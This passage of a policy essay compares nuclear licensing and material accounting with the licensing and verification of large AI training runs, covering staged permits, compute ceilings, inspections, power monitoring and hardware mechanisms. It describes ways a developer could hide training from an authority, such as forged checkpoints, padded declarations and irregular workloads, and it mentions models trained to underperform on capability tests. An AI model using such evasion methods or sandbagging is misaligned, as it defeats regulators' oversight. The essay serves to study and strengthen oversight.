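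*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses prices of $30,000 for a chip of about this speed and $2 for an hour of its use. At those prices, the chips cost $3 billion and the run about $430 million. Each day of delay costs $4.8 million if the chips stand idle.

### Permission at each stage

A reactor owner needs permission to build the reactor, and again to load fuel and run it. The owner then raises the power in steps. A training run has roughly similar stages.

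| Reactor | Training run | What an authority could know | Evidence that would let it refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit to build | Building the data centre | Owner, site, number of chips, power supply, planned security | Foreign control, weak security, no way to meter or inspect the chips |
| Fuel loading | Start of the run | Planned computation, data and code; tested security; the company's forecasts; results for its previous model | A failed security test, no reliable way to stop the run, a previous model already close to a danger limit |
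| Rise in power | Pauses at set amounts of computation | Test results for the partly trained model | Abilities above the forecast or the limit, or computation the company can't explain |

The authority would learn least about the danger at the first stage, the building permit, because the same chips can train a model, run one for customers or simulate the climate, whereas a reactor has one basic use. The permit would mainly let the authority require security and meters while they are still cheap to install. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third, which would probably keep out criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The authority could refuse a data centre whose design couldn't reach an agreed level.

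Permission to start the run matters most, because no new model exists yet. Refusing it would also be less likely to leave a company with one of Justice Douglas's white elephants than refusing a reactor its operating licence, because the company could still use its $3 billion of chips to serve customers, or rent them out.

Before the run, though, the authority could test the locks and the network but not the model. It could base a security refusal on something an inspector had seen fail, but if it refused because the model would be too dangerous, it would be relying on forecasts and on how the previous model behaved. The authority's position would be easier if the applicant had to justify the request, as in nuclear law.

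Pauses would give the authority some evidence about the model itself. The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 3, 3 × 10²⁵ on day 9 and 10²⁶ on day 29. At each point the company could save a copy of the model and test it. Reactor operators do something similar when they load fuel in small batches, but they have a reliable curve to follow, whereas a model's ability to find software flaws, for example, may improve suddenly. Two-thirds of the computation comes after day 29, so the authority would probably want at least one more pause.

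If each of the first three pauses lasted a week and the chips sat idle, the pauses would add about $100 million to the cost of the run, an increase of almost a quarter. The company could save most of that by using the chips for other work. It could also keep training while it tested the saved copy, but it would add another 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that week.

Also, if the tests on day 29 show a dangerous ability, the company already has a model with that ability, and somebody could steal it. The authority can pause the run, but that only stops the model from improving further. The NRC had a better version of this control when it let Centrus make only its first 20 kilograms of enriched uranium, because that small batch was much less dangerous than a large one.

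### Ceilings that age

Reactor licences cap power, and enrichment licences cap the share of uranium-235. These limits last because they depend on physics. Turning 20 per cent enriched uranium into weapon-grade uranium takes about as much further enrichment now as it did in 1954.

A ceiling on computation has some of the same advantages. The company can work out in advance whether it will stay under the limit, and nobody has to judge what the model can do. But the ceiling has to count all the computation used to train the weights, across every run. Otherwise a company could stop just below it, save the weights and continue training them in another run. The Lead Cascade's limit on gas would have had a similar loophole without the rule against withdrawing product.

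Even a well-written ceiling becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same level of ability. Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They found that this cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. At the average rate, a job that needs $1 million of computing today would need about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after.

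These are the costs of running models, and the cost of training them may fall at a different rate. If the computation needed to train a model of given ability also fell 13-fold a year, our company could reproduce its model with less than a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP after little more than five months, and with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year. A 13-fold annual fall is probably too fast, since part of the fall in running costs comes from cheaper chips and from competition between sellers. But even if the computation needed fell only threefold a year, the company could reproduce its model under the ceiling after about a year. Since federal rules take so long to write, an authority would have to start revising its ceiling almost as soon as it had set it.

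Estimates of the fall vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier ones ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the prices of AI services for quality and found that they only about halved in a year. The cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models produce much more text while they reason. Roodman and Bye's measure is probably more useful to an authority, because Zhu measured what buyers pay across the market, while somebody trying to get around a ceiling would look for the cheapest method.

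The authority could instead cap a model's measured ability. This limit would be more closely tied to the danger, and it would keep its meaning as training became more efficient. But it would be harder to enforce each year as the ability became available to more people. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the most advanced models by a year or less. To keep an ability rare, the authority would therefore soon have to inspect home computers.

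It would also need tests it could trust. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A laboratory can reliably measure uranium's enrichment, but a company might train its AI model to do badly on the tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls preventing this a very difficult open problem.

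Baker and colleagues conclude that nobody could keep a given level of AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They think oversight should cover the most advanced models, so that governments and companies can understand each new ability and prepare defences before it spreads. A ceiling on computation would therefore delay the spread of an ability, whereas the NRC expects its enrichment ceilings to keep working for as long as a plant runs.

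### What inspectors could confirm before the start

Inspectors could confirm a lot about the machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access to the data centres. They could check a random sample of the chips. If a company had secretly moved 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, a check of 300 places would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one empty. Those 1,000 chips could do only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, which is well below every threshold now in law and a wider margin of error than nuclear inspectors have.

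Inspectors could also try to break in, check the limits on data leaving the building, and have the staff stop a trial run on command. A day-long trial would use about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and let inspectors record the declared program's pattern of power use. But the company would have a reason to run the trial slowly, because if the authority underestimated what the chips could do, the company would have spare capacity to hide later.

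Inspectors couldn't confirm which program the company would run the following week. The NRC has the same difficulty with the settings on Urenco's centrifuges, so it relies on checks after the plant starts. An AI authority would need such checks too. Belfield suggests that auditors receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. Auditors could also send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't return an answer in time might be in use for an undeclared run.

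Some checks would require the company to reveal more of its trade secrets than others. Counting chips reveals little that a competitor could use, but checking the training itself requires someone to examine the code, data and weights, which are the most valuable things the company owns.

One answer is a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides protect. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the authority supplies the computers and controls the room they stand in, while the company controls the space around that room and everything that leaves it. The company puts in its code and weights, the authority runs its tests, and only a short result comes out, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". Another answer is Confidential Computing, a feature of some newer chips that keeps data encrypted and lets only an approved program use them. The UK's AI Security Institute has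 piloted this with Anthropic. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in this and related security features made by Intel and its competitor AMD.

An American licensing authority might not need such elaborate protection. Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, were mainly thinking of rival governments that distrust each other's inspectors. A domestic authority could send its own cleared staff to read the code and make it a crime for them to leak it. NRC inspectors already work inside a plant that uses classified centrifuges. Scher and Thiergart accept that more access can often replace missing technology. The companies would still worry about leaks, and one dishonest inspector could do great harm.

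The company's employees could help as well. A large AI project involves hundreds of them, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the authority interview them and offer rewards and protection to anyone who reports a violation. They also propose that many employees regularly visit the authority's office, so that the company can't tell who has reported something. But a company might involve only a few loyal people in a secret run.

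### Balancing the books

Compute accounting borrows its basic idea from nuclear plants. The authority works out how much computation the chips could have done and checks whether the company's declared work explains it:

unexplained capacity = total capacity − declared work − capacity lost to waiting

Our 100,000 chips have a capacity of about 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The declared run accounts for 3.1 × 10²⁶ of that. If the chips lost the other 4.7 × 10²⁶ while waiting for data, there is no unexplained capacity.

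Staff at a uranium plant can measure every term in their balance, at least approximately, but nobody can directly measure the last term in the balance for AI training. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip may use anything from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its capacity, depending on the work and how well engineers have written the program. An outsider can't work out how many operations a chip has done from any simple measurement, even of its power use.

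Suppose the chips ran at 50 per cent and the company reported 40. The difference is 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly eight times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The company could have trained a second model on a fifth of its chips, and its records would still seem to balance. To catch a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the authority would have to know the true percentage to within about 1.3 percentage points, or to within about 13 for a run of 10²⁶.

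#### Comparison with inventory differences

An error of ten percentage points is, as a share of the total, a hundred times the standard error that the NRC allows at plants with large amounts of highly enriched uranium. If an AI authority had a standard error that large and, like the NRC, investigated only discrepancies more than three times the standard error, the company could hide up to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or three-quarters as much as the declared run, without triggering an investigation.

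An authority that underestimates how efficiently a company uses its chips will also probably make the same mistake every quarter, whereas random weighing errors at a uranium plant partly cancel out over time. After a year of ten-point errors, the hidden computation would be as large as the entire declared run.

However, a large error matters only if it could hide a dangerous training run. An error of 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be tolerable if only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues expect this kind of accounting to work best in the early years of a system of controls, before more efficient training makes small runs more powerful. As the compute needed to produce a dangerous model fell, the same error would hide more of the runs the authority was looking for.

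#### Three ways to estimate the missing term

Baker and colleagues describe three methods. In the first, the authority assumes the company is efficient. It estimates the highest utilisation a good engineer could achieve and works out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken. Our company used 216 million. If the authority thinks 50 per cent utilisation was achievable, the declared run should have taken only 173 million, and the company has to account for the other 43 million. This keeps the authority from underestimating the company's efficiency, but an honest company with a slow program would fail the test. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such a company technical help, which would also lower its electricity bill.

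In the second method, the authority estimates the number of operations from measurements such as each chip's power use, and then has to account for repeated operations. In each training step, the chips calculate the model's output and then use intermediate results from that calculation to work out how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much computation. Engineers often have the chips recalculate the intermediate results because this can be faster than fetching stored ones.

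If the chips repeat the whole first part, they do four units of work where the model needs only three. A run that uses 40 per cent of the chips' capacity for useful work would then use about 53 per cent in total. The extra computation comes to about 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company could claim that a hidden run of that size was repetition. An authority could limit how much repetition it accepts, but allowing none would make training considerably less efficient.

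In the third method, the authority compares the pattern of power use with what the declared work should produce. In most large training runs, the chips repeatedly calculate together and then stop to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre declared to be running a finished model for users. A meter taking two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96 per cent of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate.

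Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding a run. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of watching still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model this way also took 93 to 267 per cent more computation. At that rate, 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden training would achieve only as much as about 2 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training, though that is still above the EU threshold.

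This is good evidence that a cheap meter could help, and it partly fills a gap. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that no published study had measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms. But these data centres were simulated and were declared to be doing no training. Our company has permission to train, so the authority would expect a training rhythm and would have to find a second, weaker one underneath it. Researchers have begun to work with real equipment. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current in an Nvidia H200 chip, including some taken while the researchers hid periods of training within the declared work of serving users.

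#### Running part of the work again

The books are reliable only if the work declared in them is accurate, so the authority also needs to check that the declared run took place. It can do this by repeating part of the run. The company saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data it used. The authority picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the earlier copy and checks that the result is close to the later copy. The match doesn't have to be exact because chips introduce small random differences.

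If our company saves a copy every hour, it has 2,160 intervals. If it has faked a tenth of them, the authority would have a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one fake by repeating 30. This would cost about $6 million, or 1.4 per cent of the cost of the run. But a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need a hundred hours to repeat each interval, and so about four months to repeat all 30. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need less than two weeks. The small cluster proposed for checking might therefore have to be as big as a data centre that was considered large a few years ago.

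The company must not know in advance which intervals the authority will choose. *OVIG* (2026) describes a protocol for customers who pay a provider to train a model. The provider first commits to a record of the whole run, which it can't alter later. A committee then repeats randomly selected parts of the run, and the provider gets paid only if all of them pass.

A dishonest company might also forge the record. It could join pieces of two runs, and a random check would probably miss the single point where they meet. It could also write "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data. Baker and colleagues list possible defences, such as requiring the company to start from random weights and use its data in a random order. The authority can also check that each saved copy of the model has memorised some of the data it was most recently trained on, as a real copy would have. Researchers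 have tested these defences only in a few experiments. Random ordering also doesn't work when a model generates its own data during training, which is common in later stages.

The company could also cheat by declaring too much work. It could list the same job twice, or pad a program with calculations that it never performs, to account for the computing used by a secret run. Duplicates are fairly easy to find, but Baker and colleagues think padding would be the hardest of these tricks to detect.

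Cryptography could eventually make repetition unnecessary. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a company can already produce a mathematical proof that it carried out each training step on particular data and weights, and combine these proofs into one certificate for a whole run. The proofs take a lot of computation, so researchers are starting with small adjustments to existing models.

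#### Certificates from the chips

The chips could keep the records. Many already have "secure boot", which is meant to let them run only approved system software. That software could record what each chip did and sign the record with a secret key. The authority could check these signed records against the company's declarations. The chip would also count its records, so that the company couldn't discard one unnoticed. The two-sided reports on uranium shipments serve a similar purpose.

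This would avoid most of the guesswork about utilisation, if the chips were secure. Security researchers have broken many such features, and the company can take the chips apart in its own building. Baker and colleagues think existing chips probably have unfixable flaws. Replacing 4 million chips, about as many as Nvidia sold to data centres in 2023, would cost around $120 billion.

Separate devices would be easier to add to old chips and easier to secure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The company would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. The authority would get evidence about the work without keeping a copy of the company's secrets.

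Some designs would stop the chips as well as check them. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. Petrie and colleagues would put each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which could enforce a limit on training or halt a run that failed a test. Our company might get a licence for 10²⁵ FLOP and have to apply for more on the third day. This would give the authority much the same power the AEC once had through its fuel loans.

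#### When the books don't balance

An AI authority would have more false alarms than the NRC, so it probably couldn't make a company stop work as soon as a test showed a possible problem. Baker and colleagues suggest that it first ask for an explanation, then inspect the suspicious part of the site more closely, then demand to see more of the code. In an extreme case it could order the company to switch off its chips. Switching off all 100,000 for two weeks would cost $67 million, so the authority would need to be fairly sure of its measurements first.

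### What exists in late 2026

Inspectors could use the simplest checks now if the law gave them access. The checks that would find a hidden run inside a declared data centre are mostly experiments or designs. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of further research.

| Check | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras, site electricity meters | Usable now | Show which machines are there and how much power they use, but not what they compute |
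| Interviews and rewards for informants | Usable now, and common in other industries | Somebody has to know and be willing to talk |
| Repeating parts of a run | Protocols and small experiments | Needs a large trusted cluster; forged records |
| Recognising training from power use | Simulations, and measurements on a real chip | Little testing at real sites |
| Accounting for all of a site's capacity | Design | Uncertain utilisation, repeated operations |
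| Cryptographic proofs of training | Early systems | Cost |
| Certificates signed by chips | Design that uses some existing security features | Owners may be able to break the security |
| Chips that stop without a licence | Design | Nobody has yet built a case that reliably resists a government |

### How far the comparison with uranium holds

The similarities mostly help the authority find a training run. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, our data centre uses about 140 megawatts. That is far less than the AEC's diffusion plants used, but 35 times what Union Carbide estimated in 1960 that a small secret centrifuge plant would need. A data centre of this size is hard to hide from neighbours, power companies or infrared cameras.

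Few companies can carry out such a run, and few make the equipment. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. According to O'Gara and colleagues, advanced AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so the authority could track them without burdening most of the electronics industry. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022.

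An authority could therefore account for chips much as the NRC accounts for uranium, with numbered items and reports from both buyer and seller. Chips stay where somebody puts them, so an inspector can count them again later. Computation, however, leaves no material to measure afterward. AEC inspectors could return to Apollo in November 1965 and weigh the remaining uranium. If our company finishes a secret run in March, the chips will look the same in April, and the only evidence may be in the company's own records.

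A trained model is also much easier to steal than uranium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fits on a two-terabyte drive, which Baker and colleagues price at $90. Stealing uranium leaves a shortage that somebody may eventually notice, but copying weights leaves the originals in place, so even perfect accounts would not reveal the theft. The authority would have to depend on guards, restrictions on outgoing data and tests of both to protect against theft.

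A company could also divide the run among smaller sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have as many chips as our data centre, and better methods of training over long distances would let them work as one. Each site might be too small to need a licence. The law could count all the computation that goes into one model, but inspectors would still have to find and watch the smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips instead. A group of 128 chips might have fast links within the group and a link to the outside that is fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for efficient training with other groups.

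Finally, a model can keep gaining abilities after the 90 days end. Developers usually train it further on particular skills, connect it to other software and let it reason for longer, and much of this takes far less computation than the original run. Enriched uranium, by contrast, stays at the same enrichment until somebody puts it back through a plant large enough to need a licence. A training licence would therefore have to cover later changes to the model. The authority could let the company make minor changes without permission and require approval for major ones, as section 50.59 does for reactor owners, but the company would again be the first to judge which changes were minor.
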